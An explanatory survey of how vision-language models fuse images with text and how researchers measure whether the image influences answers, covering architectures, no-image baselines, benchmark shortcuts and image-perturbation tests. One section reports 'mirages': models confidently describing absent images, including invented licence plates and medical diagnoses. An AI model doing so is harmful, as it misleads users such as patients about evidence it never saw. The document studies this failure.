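# Multimodal fusion in vision-language models: how much visual input shapes the generated text

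## How does an image enter a language model, and what counts as shaping the text?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read invoices and charts, and answer questions about pictures. Most VLMs join a language model to a component that turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. *Fusion* is the step or steps at which image and text information combine.

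Generated text can seem grounded in an image when it isn't. A language model has learned a lot about how things usually look, and many questions about images have a likely answer that can be guessed without seeing them. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys work in which VLMs relied heavily on text and ignored the visual input, yet still scored competitively on vision-language tasks. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the image influenced the answer.

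### From tokens to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To generate text, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Each token starts as a vector, which each layer of the model then revises. The vector at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state. *LatentLens* (2026) labels hidden states by position and layer, which is useful because image information can be present at one position or layer and absent at another. After the last layer, a matrix converts the latest hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*Vision Inference Former*, 2026).

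Positions exchange information through attention. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. Attention compares each position's query with the keys of the positions it can draw on, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. *SAGE* (2026) gives the standard formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the keys. Because the weights sum to one, more weight on one token leaves less for the others. In most language models attention is also causal, meaning that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

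### One image through a typical model

Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model that Meta released in October 2026, follows the most common design, and the paper *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists its dimensions. Its vision encoder is a 50-layer network with about 1.8 billion parameters. The encoder divides a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels into 32 rows of 32 patches, each 14 pixels square, and computes a vector for each of the 1,024 patches. A downsampling step then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 256 vectors, one for each area of 28 by 28 pixels.

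A connector, here a small two-layer network and a linear projection, maps each of the 256 vectors to a vector of 6,656 numbers, the size the language model uses for words. The resulting visual tokens match no entry in the model's vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, but they occupy places in the sequence as words do. The language model, a 52-layer decoder, processes the visual tokens and the prompt as one sequence, and its attention layers fuse the visual and text information.

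In the standard pipeline that *Vision Inference Former* describes, the visual tokens come before the prompt, so under causal attention they cannot attend to it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this is true of Google's Gemma 3, even though its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. The decoder therefore processes the visual tokens identically whether the user asks about the banana or the tablecloth under it, and it can select what is relevant only at the text positions. T5Gemma 2, a relative of Gemma 3, avoids this limit by passing image and prompt together through an encoder with attention in both directions.

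The distance between the image and the text being generated can also matter. Most of Muse Glimmer's layers limit attention to a window of 2,048 tokens, with an unrestricted layer at regular intervals. Once the text extends beyond that window from the image, only the unrestricted layers can attend to the visual tokens directly.

### Other ways in

Cross-attention keeps the image out of the text sequence. Extra layers inside the language model take their queries from the text and their keys and values from the visual features, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. The approach goes back to early vision-language networks such as ViLBERT and LXMERT, according to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), and DeepMind's Flamingo brought it to large language models in 2022. In MOSS-VL, a current example, 12 of the 48 layers, one in every four, are cross-attention layers, and the rest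 operate on text alone, according to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026). Each cross-attention layer has a learned gate, a fusion weight that scales how much visual information the layer adds.

*CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) compares cross-attention with inserting visual tokens into the text. Two of the differences it lists affect how the image can influence the text. With insertion, each text position splits its attention between words and image, whereas cross-attention computes attention to the image separately. Insertion models also update the visual tokens at every layer, while plain cross-attention models reuse the same encoder output. In a simulated video-captioning task, insertion ran at 1.2 frames per second, compared with 6.8 for cross-attention, and used nearly five times the memory. Insertion is still the dominant approach, although cross-attention came within a few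 percent of it on most benchmarks when both were trained identically.

*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) adds up the attention weight on visual tokens as one gauge of how strongly a model draws on the image. This sum can fall towards zero in an insertion model, but it always equals one in a cross-attention layer because the layer attends only to visual tokens, even where the gate lets almost nothing through.

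A high-resolution image can yield thousands of visual tokens. Query-based connectors reduce that number with a smaller set of learned query vectors, which attend to the encoder's full output and pass on only the information they collect. *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes a recent connector of this kind and tests it on the open model LLaVA-1.5, in one setting with 144 visual tokens instead of the usual 576. Any detail the queries fail to collect never reaches the language model, so a VLM of this kind can miss part of a picture even if its decoder makes full use of every visual token it receives.

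Natively multimodal models instead treat pieces of the image as ordinary tokens from the start. *From Pixels to Words* (2026), which introduces a model of this type called NEO-ov, credits Fuyu and EVE with showing that this could work. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 is a current example. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, multiplies each by a single matrix, and adds a code for the patch's position. The 31-billion-parameter version keeps a separate encoder of 550 million parameters.

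Published models differ in too many other respects to show whether the choice of route affects how well a model handles images. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained all the variants from scratch on common data with equal total computation. They classify each design by its *fusion boundary*, the first layer in which visual and text tokens can interact. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the version with an encoder averaged 44.4% on visual question answering, and the version without one averaged 39.0%. The gap was widest on questions that require reading text or charts, at 38.2% against 25.2%. Adding the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters to the shared network did not close the gap. Reserving those parameters for visual tokens in the first eight shared layers closed it, with a score of 45.0%, but reserving them in the last eight gave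 only 35.1%. Performance therefore seems to depend on giving visual tokens their own processing early in the model, whether before or after the fusion boundary.

Papers use different names for these designs. Hoche and colleagues call the Muse Glimmer pattern early fusion because image and text combine before the decoder, and reserve late fusion for models like Flamingo that combine them inside it. Other papers apply "late fusion" to any model with a separate encoder. It is safer to specify where image and text combine than to rely on these names.

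### The distribution with the image and without it

All these designs end in the same kind of output, a probability for each possible next token, and that gives a common place to look for the image's influence. With the image, the probability of a token y is

p(y | image, prompt, earlier tokens).

The no-image condition uses the same model and the same question with the image removed. It yields the no-image distribution,

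p(y | no image, prompt, earlier tokens).

Shin (2026), in *BTS*, measures a token's probability without the image by deleting the visual tokens and running the network again on the same prompt and the same words written so far. The basic measure of the image's influence on a token is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the image to its probability without it. A positive value means that the image raised the token's probability, a negative value that it lowered it, and zero that it made no difference. Contrastive decoding, a family of methods for choosing tokens, builds on the same comparison.

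Shin calls the log ratio pointwise mutual information, but only by analogy. True pointwise mutual information would divide by the token's average probability over all the images that might have accompanied the question. The log ratio uses the token's probability when the image is missing from the input in place of that average.

An alternative is to keep the hole filled. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, replace the picture with a uniform grey one of the same size, so that every token keeps its position. Their "visual information gain" is the model's average error on the text with the grey image minus its error with the real one, which amounts to the log ratio averaged over the tokens of the correct text. The drawback is that no model has met a plain grey image in training. As a check, they substituted a different real image of the same type and got similar figures: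 0.89 instead of 0.82 for a model with an encoder, and 0.09 instead of 0.10 for one without. (The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms; 0.69 nats correspond to a doubling of probability.)

The measure can show when a model's progress has nothing to do with vision. While Ge and colleagues trained a small encoder-free model on document images, its error on the accompanying text fell by 0.83 nats. Substituting the grey image never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement was in predicting language. Encoder-free models can make more use of images than this. For Gemma 4 12B and two other public encoder-free families, the arrangement of the image patches alone lowered the error on documents by 0.53 to 0.76 nats, which makes the correct token about 1.7 to 2.1 times as probable on average.

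### A green banana

Suppose the image shows a green banana and the prompt asks for its colour. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Without the image | With the image | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| "green" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.0 | +2.08 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0 |

The image raises the probability of "green" eightfold, but under greedy decoding the model still writes "yellow". Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities, show how close the image came to changing the answer. Without the image, the log-odds of "green" against "yellow" are ln(0.05/0.90), or −2.89. With it, they are ln(0.40/0.55), or −0.32. The image shifts the log-odds by 2.57, which is the difference between the two log ratios in the table, but changing the answer would take a shift of more than 2.89. The same shift would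 have been enough if the initial preference for "yellow" had been below 2.57. Shin distinguishes cases like this, where the image lowers a token's probability but the token stays in first place, from "blind trust", where the image hardly alters the distribution.

Did the image shape the text, then? That depends on which of four things one is asking, and studies often run them together.

One question is whether image information is present inside the model. In the example it must be, because the probabilities changed. But information can also be in the hidden states without affecting the output. Hoche and colleagues compared hidden states from runs with and without the image on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, and found larger differences for correct and confident answers than for incorrect and uncertain ones. Such a difference shows that some information from the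 image reached the hidden states, but not that it included the colour.

The log ratio measures how much the image moves the probabilities, which in this example is a lot. Whether the image changes the written text also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding gives "yellow" with or without the image, while sampling would give "green" 40% of the time with the image and 5% without it.

Whether the image makes the answer right is a separate question, and in this case it does not. If the banana were ripe, the model would be right in both conditions, but the image would not have contributed to the correct answer. If someone photographed a ripe banana under a green lamp, the image might change the answer from "yellow" to "green" and make it wrong. Visual reliance is how far the output depends on the image, as shown by how the output changes when the image changes, so it is not a form of accuracy.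 One study could examine the banana model's internals and report that it registers the colour, while another could examine its answers and report that it ignores the picture, without the two disagreeing about the facts.

### What the image is up against

The preference for "yellow" can come from three textual sources, and the no-image distribution lumps them together.

Text in the prompt can influence the answer. The wording of "What colour is this ripe banana?" favours "yellow", and a caption pasted above the question could favour it more directly. Knowledge stored during training can also influence the answer, since the model's training text mentioned far more yellow bananas than green ones. Hoche and colleagues give the example of a VLM that is shown a picture of a blue orange and asked for its colour, and may confidently answer "orange". The question's wording and stored knowledge together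 produce what researchers call the language prior, the answer a model favours before any image evidence.

The third source is the model's own earlier words. In Shin's example, once a caption reads "a plate with a knife and", the next word is likely to be "fork" whether or not the picture contains one. *SAGE* notes that attention during generation runs jointly over the visual tokens and the text written so far. In an insertion model, each new sentence therefore adds more tokens that share attention with the visual tokens.

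Earlier words complicate the log ratio in a way the other two sources do not, because the image may have influenced them. Suppose the model is given the picture of the green banana and writes "This banana is not ripe yet, and its skin is". The no-image run receives the same words and will probably also rank "green" first. The log ratio for "green" then drops to nearly zero, even though the model might never have written "not ripe" without the picture.

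## How well do models answer when the image is taken away?

The simplest way to test whether a question needs its image is to ask it without the image. Researchers in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about images, have long compared their models with baselines that receive only the question. These baselines did well on the original VQA dataset of 2015 because many types of question have one common answer. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed as a cat-and-mouse game, in which dataset designers closed one shortcut and models learned another.

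VQA v2 (2017) pairs each question with two images that have different answers. If one shows a yellow banana and the other a green one, a model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and gets at most one right. VQA-CP (2018) uses training and test sets with different common answers, so a model loses points if it repeats the answers that were common in training. This probably works less well on current VLMs, because they can also learn that bananas are usually yellow from web text, which benchmark designers don't control.

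By 2024 the problem had come back in VLM benchmarks. According to *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the MMStar team found that models could answer roughly half the items in six popular benchmarks without the image, and built a set that leaves such items out. The same year, *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar filter to MMMU, a collection of 11,500 college-level questions with pictures. Four text-only language models tried each question ten times, and a model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. *MMMU-Pro* dropped every question that at least three of the four could answer. Given an MMMU question about the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in a figure, Llama 3 replied that it could not see the image, then chose the right sequence from general knowledge of biology.

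Yue and colleagues sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and human experts working with GPT-4o raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. A further check reduced the set to 1,730 questions. A second version puts each question inside a screenshot or photograph, so the model receives no separate text. With the images, GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% in the ten-option format and 49.7% on the screenshots. Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% in the ten-option format. The official MMMU-Pro score averages the ten-option and screenshot versions. Yue and colleagues warned that subtle statistical shortcuts might remain.

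### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first tested models with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories. They sent questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image and no hint that one was missing. A mirage is a confident description of an image that was never supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342. Asked which celestial object the image showed, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and another the Moon.

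The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. A common evaluation instruction, which tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, raised it to between 90% and 100% for most of the models. The models produced fewer mirages through the companies' chat interfaces than through direct access, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and the frequent diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. However, the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the test did not isolate the effect of the missing image.

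The scoring is looser than the definition. GPT-5 judged the responses only on whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Everything else counted as a mirage, including answers that described nothing visual. The rate therefore measures how often a model fails to point out that the input is incomplete. That is a serious fault if a patient's photograph fails to upload, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes an attempt to train it away. But it is a different fault from ignoring an image that is there, since a model that invents an X-ray when it has none might still read a real one closely.

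### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Averaged over the benchmarks, each model kept 70–80% of its accuracy when the visual input was removed. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

The retained share includes questions that a model answers correctly by chance. VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark among the six, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing gets about half of them right. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a retained share of about 63%, even though it used no information from the text.

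A fairer version subtracts the chance score c from both accuracies before dividing:

corrected share = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

The chance-corrected share is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. It is 0 when the model does no better than chance without images, and 1 when the images add nothing. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly (47.9%) without images and scored 76.0% with them, so the uncorrected share is 0.63. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, which makes chance accuracy 25% and the corrected share 22.9/51.0, or 0.45.

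The reported figures are enough to repeat the calculation for three models on three benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM covers clinical medicine and MicroVQA covers microscopy, and questions in both have five answer options.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Retained share | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
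| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Even after the correction, the models get between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of their above-chance accuracy from the text alone, which is a lot for tests of visual understanding. But for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, the images added more accuracy than the model achieved without them. These two rows contradict one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added for every pairing of model and benchmark.

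Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro scores highest on every benchmark with the images and lowest on every benchmark without them. It may depend more on the images, or it may have declined to answer more often when they were missing, which would lower its accuracy because a refusal scores zero. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

The MMMU-Pro rows may also compare scores from different formats. Their with-image scores are identical to those in Google DeepMind's published comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) states that the company's MMMU-Pro scores average the ten-option and screenshot versions. If Asadi and colleagues took their with-image scores from that comparison, their scores without images come from an easier format. Rescaling each score by its own chance level would then put GPT-5.1's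 corrected share at 0.42, or at 0.56 if the questions without images also had ten options, contrary to the paper's description.

### Where the answers come from

General knowledge accounts for some of the accuracy that remains without the image, as with the bacteriophage. Patterns in a benchmark's questions and wrong options can account for more. To test how much a model can gain from these patterns, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest set of multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model beat all the frontier VLMs they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points. Its written justifications were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Qwen2.5 came out about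 nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in pretraining.

This result counts strongly against ReXVQA, whose wording evidently gives away many of the answers. It is weaker evidence about VLMs. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, an advantage the radiologists did not have, and testing a model that receives no images doesn't show whether VLMs use the images they receive.

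Models may also answer correctly without images because they memorized test questions during training. When the prompt named the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that its training data included the questions or similar ones. All the prompts in the main experiments also named the benchmark, so the no-image accuracies above are probably somewhat higher as a result.

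Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of withholding the image from GPT-5.1. In one, they asked the question without mentioning that the image was missing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23, better with it in five, and equally well in two.

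Asadi and colleagues infer that models have two modes of operation, and that a model behaving as if it had an image picks up cues it misses when it knowingly guesses. If so, designers who use explicit guessing to remove questions that can be answered without the image will miss many of them. This warning seems sound, because the same questions yield different no-image scores under different prompts. The two-mode account is more speculative, because the sentence added to the prompt also asked the model for its reasons and may simply have made it more cautious. Asadi and colleagues describe their explanation as inferential and call for work on the models' internals to test it.

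### Cleaning a benchmark

One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues do this with a procedure called B-Clean. They test each candidate model on the benchmark without images, remove every question that at least one model answered correctly, and then test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of each benchmark.

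| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The lower scores don't necessarily reflect the models' true visual ability, because B-Clean would remove questions even from a perfect benchmark. If the text of a five-option question gave no help and three models guessed independently, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so B-Clean would remove 49% of such questions by chance. With four options, it would remove 58%. In practice it removed 74–77%, which is well above those figures, but much of that loss could still be due to chance.

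The remaining questions are also a skewed sample. They include questions that need the image, but also questions whose text points to a wrong option, questions that are simply very hard, and any with a mistake in the answer key. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because of how the questions were chosen. It had missed all 240 of them without images, so it would have scored zero if it had repeated the same answers with the images. Its 37 or so correct answers are therefore all cases in which its answer changed, though some would have changed anyway because the models' answers vary from run to run.

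Most of the gain from images comes from questions that B-Clean discards. On all of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with images and 456 without, a net gain of 185. The cleaned set accounts for only 37 of that gain. The other 148, or 80%, come from questions that at least one model had answered correctly without the image.

Asadi and colleagues point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Those reversals are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro by about five questions out of 428, and fell behind it on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM by about ten out of 514.

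The paper says that B-Clean scores support only relative comparisons among the models used for the cleaning. It claims that current evaluations often cannot distinguish visual understanding from skilled inference without the picture, not that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. Correcting for chance lowers the 70–80% figure considerably but does not refute this claim.

### Questions without options

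Multiple-choice questions help a model that can't see the image, because it can guess correctly by chance or rule out some of the options. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) used free-form answers instead in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They collected 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. One was a harder version of the original question, one combined smaller questions about what the image shows, one combined such questions with the original, and one was written from the image alone. Eleven VLMs answered, and a separate language model judged whether their answers matched the reference answers.

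Six of the eleven models, all open, also answered without the images. Their accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, and on the new ones it was never above 9.4%. These scores are far below the 32–50% in the *Mirage* figures, even though other studies find strong textual shortcuts in several of the source benchmarks. The missing answer options probably explain much of the difference, but the models were also smaller, and a model that declines to answer without a picture scores zero here. Singla and colleagues did not run the proprietary models without images because of the cost, so these data don't show whether a frontier model would have done better.

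With the images present, every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal, for instance, scored 49.8% on the original questions and 10.0% on these. The authors take the pattern across question types as a first sign that models rely on the wording, but concede that the new questions may just be harder. The results without images favour the second explanation. Phi-4 could answer only 5.2% of the original questions and 3.0% of the image-derived ones from the text. That two-point difference is too small to explain a 40-point gap, unless the original wording helped mainly by directing the model to the relevant part of the image. The image-derived questions were also difficult for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the reference answers. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers to them, compared with 12–22% for the other types.

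Singla and colleagues also report that open models dropped the most on these questions, but Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, scored highest overall at 42.0%.

Two attempts to raise the scores are harder to interpret. Adding a related question about the image, with its answer, to the prompt raised average accuracy by 8 to 18.5 points, depending on the question type. Such examples can put visual facts into words, so the gain may show that the models reason well enough when given those facts as text. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and properly formatted answers, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.9% to as much as 58.4% on questions from unfamiliar sources. The paper concludes that training can reduce reliance on the text. But the no-image test covered other models, and higher accuracy alone does not show that a model relies more on the image.

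### A caption in place of the picture

Worked examples helped the models, so some pictures may be needed only for facts that a sentence could supply. Fu and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks with eight open VLMs of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered with the real image, with nothing useful in its place, and with a short caption written by another VLM, InternVL3-14B.

In about a third of model-benchmark pairs, models did at least as well with a caption as with the image. Captions worked worst where the answer depends on shapes and positions. In one example from CLEVR, a benchmark of simple geometric scenes, the caption described a half-hidden yellow object as apparently cylindrical or rounded. The model given the image correctly called it a cube, while the model given the caption called it a cylinder.

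If a model does well with a caption in place of the image, a general description contains enough visual information for the task. The model may still need that information, since the caption was made from the image. The no-image condition tests whether it needs any, and the results vary greatly between benchmarks. On RefCOCO, where the task is to describe a marked region of a photograph, average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 1.6% without the image. On CountBench, a counting test, it fell from 78.6% to 9.5%. On the original MMMU, it fell only from 46.5% to 42.7%.

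Yue and colleagues report that random choice scores 22.1% on MMMU's validation set. Subtracting this lowers the share of the score that models retain without images only from 0.92 to 0.84, so for these models MMMU is almost entirely a test of text and knowledge.

InternVL3.5-30B scored 45.3% on MMMU with the images. The ratios that Fu and colleagues report imply that it scored about 48% with no image and about 57% with a caption. So the images contained information that the model could use, but its score did not improve when it had to extract that information through its own vision encoder. A no-image test alone would have suggested that the images were irrelevant.

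### Twenty-three benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues surveyed a wider set of 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, using a majority vote of three VLMs from the Cambrian-1 family. They replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark, because models may behave unpredictably when given a blank one. They also measured chance directly, by replacing both the image and the text at random, so their figures need no correction formula.

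When given the right question but the wrong image, the models beat this baseline by 35 percentage points on AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and by 26 on GQA, which covers everyday photographs. The margin was 17.5 points on ScienceQA and between 11 and 13 on TextVQA, ChartQA and MMMU. The text gave the models some advantage even on benchmarks designed to be visual, such as BLINK and RealWorldQA.

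The reverse test, which pairs the right image with the wrong question, revealed a shortcut that question-only baselines cannot detect. When only one option matches the image, a model can choose it without knowing the question. On MMBench, the models beat the random baseline by 41 points without the relevant question. MMMU-Pro and MMStar, both built to stop models from answering by text alone, also have this weakness.

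Only four of the 23 benchmarks passed both tests: MME, POPE, V* and a set based on the COCO photographs. MME and POPE ask yes-or-no questions about each image, where the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to another. VQA v2 similarly paired each question with two images that have different answers. In either design, a model that uses only one of its inputs will get one of the two answers wrong.

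A benchmark's average can also hide large differences among its questions. The COCO set looks sound overall, but models do well on its relative location questions from the text alone. On ScienceQA questions for the last three years of school, models get most of their accuracy from the text. No single figure for how much VLMs depend on images could be right for all of these questions.

### Do larger models need the image less?

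Fu and colleagues report that larger models depend less on the image, as might be expected if larger language models know more. Over all nine benchmarks, visual dependence (one minus the retained share) fell from 73–74% in models with 1 or 2 billion parameters to 68–70% in those with 30 billion.

That difference is a few points among eight models, and it disappears on MMMU, the benchmark where knowledge ought to help most. On MMMU, visual dependence was higher in the larger models of all three families. It rose from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 14.7% at 14 billion in InternVL3, and from 18.6% at 2 billion to 19.9% at 30 billion in Qwen3-VL. InternVL3.5 had negative values at every size, meaning that it did better without the images, but the images hurt the larger versions less.

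Madaan and colleagues found that larger Cambrian-1 models scored higher on MMMU from text alone, from the image alone, and from the two together. This may explain why the trend in visual dependence is unstable. Visual dependence is a ratio calculated from two accuracies, and both can rise as models get larger. Whether the ratio rises or falls depends on which accuracy grows faster, and that could easily vary with the model family and the test.

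### The test and the model

A high score without images is strong evidence that a test is a poor measure of visual skill. If a model can get 43% on MMMU without the images, then a score of 47% with them does not demonstrate visual skill, whatever the reason for the first score. This finding applies only to the model and format tested, since a model with more knowledge or more exposure to the benchmark might score higher without images. A low score is weaker evidence that the test does measure visual skill, because the model may have refused to answer or the prompt may have discouraged it from guessing.

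A model's score without the image shows what it can do without one, not what it does when it has one. GPT-5.1 answered 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, a net gain of 185. But an image can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the number of questions it got right only with the image could be anywhere from 185 to 586.

If a model answers a question correctly both with and without the image, the comparison doesn't show whether it used the image when it had it. When a model shown a ripe banana says it is yellow, the answer could come from the picture or from the language prior. Both explanations predict the same answer once the image is removed, but showing the model a green banana can distinguish them. Because of this ambiguity, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which labels answers as mirage-like by comparing those given with and without the image, treats the label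 as a proxy.

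## Does the answer change when the image is blank, damaged or swapped?

Removing the image leaves an unusual prompt, a question about a missing picture, so a model may refuse or guess in ways it otherwise would not. Altering the image instead keeps the prompt in its normal form. Researchers can also alter only the part of the picture that the question is about, to test whether the model uses that part or only the scene around it.

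Every kind of change leaves some way for the right answer to survive, even in a model that uses images.

| Change | What the model loses | How the original answer can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | All visual content | The question gives the answer away |
| Unrelated image | The original content | The same answer happens to fit both images |
| Noise or blur everywhere | Fine detail | Coarse shapes are enough |
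| Dropped visual tokens | Part of the encoder's output | The remaining tokens hold the same information |
| Masked or blurred region | The object in question | The surroundings or outline reveal it |
| Swapped object | The object, replaced by another | A second example remains in the picture |

An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't use the image. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models shown noise instead of photographs still averaged over 95% on ordinary scenes, though they did much worse on unusual ones. This result, like a high score with no image, doesn't show that the models failed to use the photographs when they had them. High accuracy doesn't show that a model used the image, either. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy can stay high even among answers that are unaffected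 by the loss of visual detail.

A changed answer needs checking too, because any unusual input might disrupt the model's output. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) tests whether the answer changes to fit the new image, and whether a swap unrelated to the task leaves accuracy unchanged. The unrelated swap lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. In an example from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), an edit removed the stroller from a photograph of a woman pushing one, and Qwen3.5-9B correctly changed its answer from "stroller" to "none".

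An unrelated image is a crude substitute because it adds evidence of its own. *VC-OPD* (2026) describes a training method that compares original and altered images to estimate which words depend on the picture. Randomly dropping parts of the image raised the trained model's average score from 46.6 to 48.3, but an unrelated image lowered it to 44.4. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes a more demanding test, which swaps in a similar image with a different correct answer, so a model that repeats its correct first answer will be wrong.

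### Losing most of the picture

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, worked mainly with 300 questions from the POPE benchmark, each about whether a given object is in a photograph. They deleted visual tokens at random before they reached the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% in accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B did slightly better with 25% deleted than with none deleted.

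This does not mean that the models can do without the image. Attention inside the vision encoder has already spread information between patches, as Lan and colleagues point out, so a quarter of the tokens may describe most of the picture. With no usable image, all seven models in the study scored only 50–57% on POPE, where guessing gets half the questions right. (The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* explains that this "no image" condition was in fact a black image.)

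Damaging the pixels themselves had a larger effect. When the researchers blacked out the top half and the bottom-left quarter of the image, POPE accuracy fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. Lan and colleagues consider this a small loss for such severe damage. With a quarter of the image visible, the models kept about 59–68% of their above-chance accuracy.

Even that figure overstates the models' performance, because "no" is an easy answer when nothing is visible. When the test also offered "unknown" as an option, four of the seven models answered "no" to every question about a black image. With three-quarters of the picture black, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell only from 96% to 95% on absent objects, but from 92% to 61% on objects that were present. Some of its "no" answers about present objects were true of what remained visible, if the object was in the blacked-out part.

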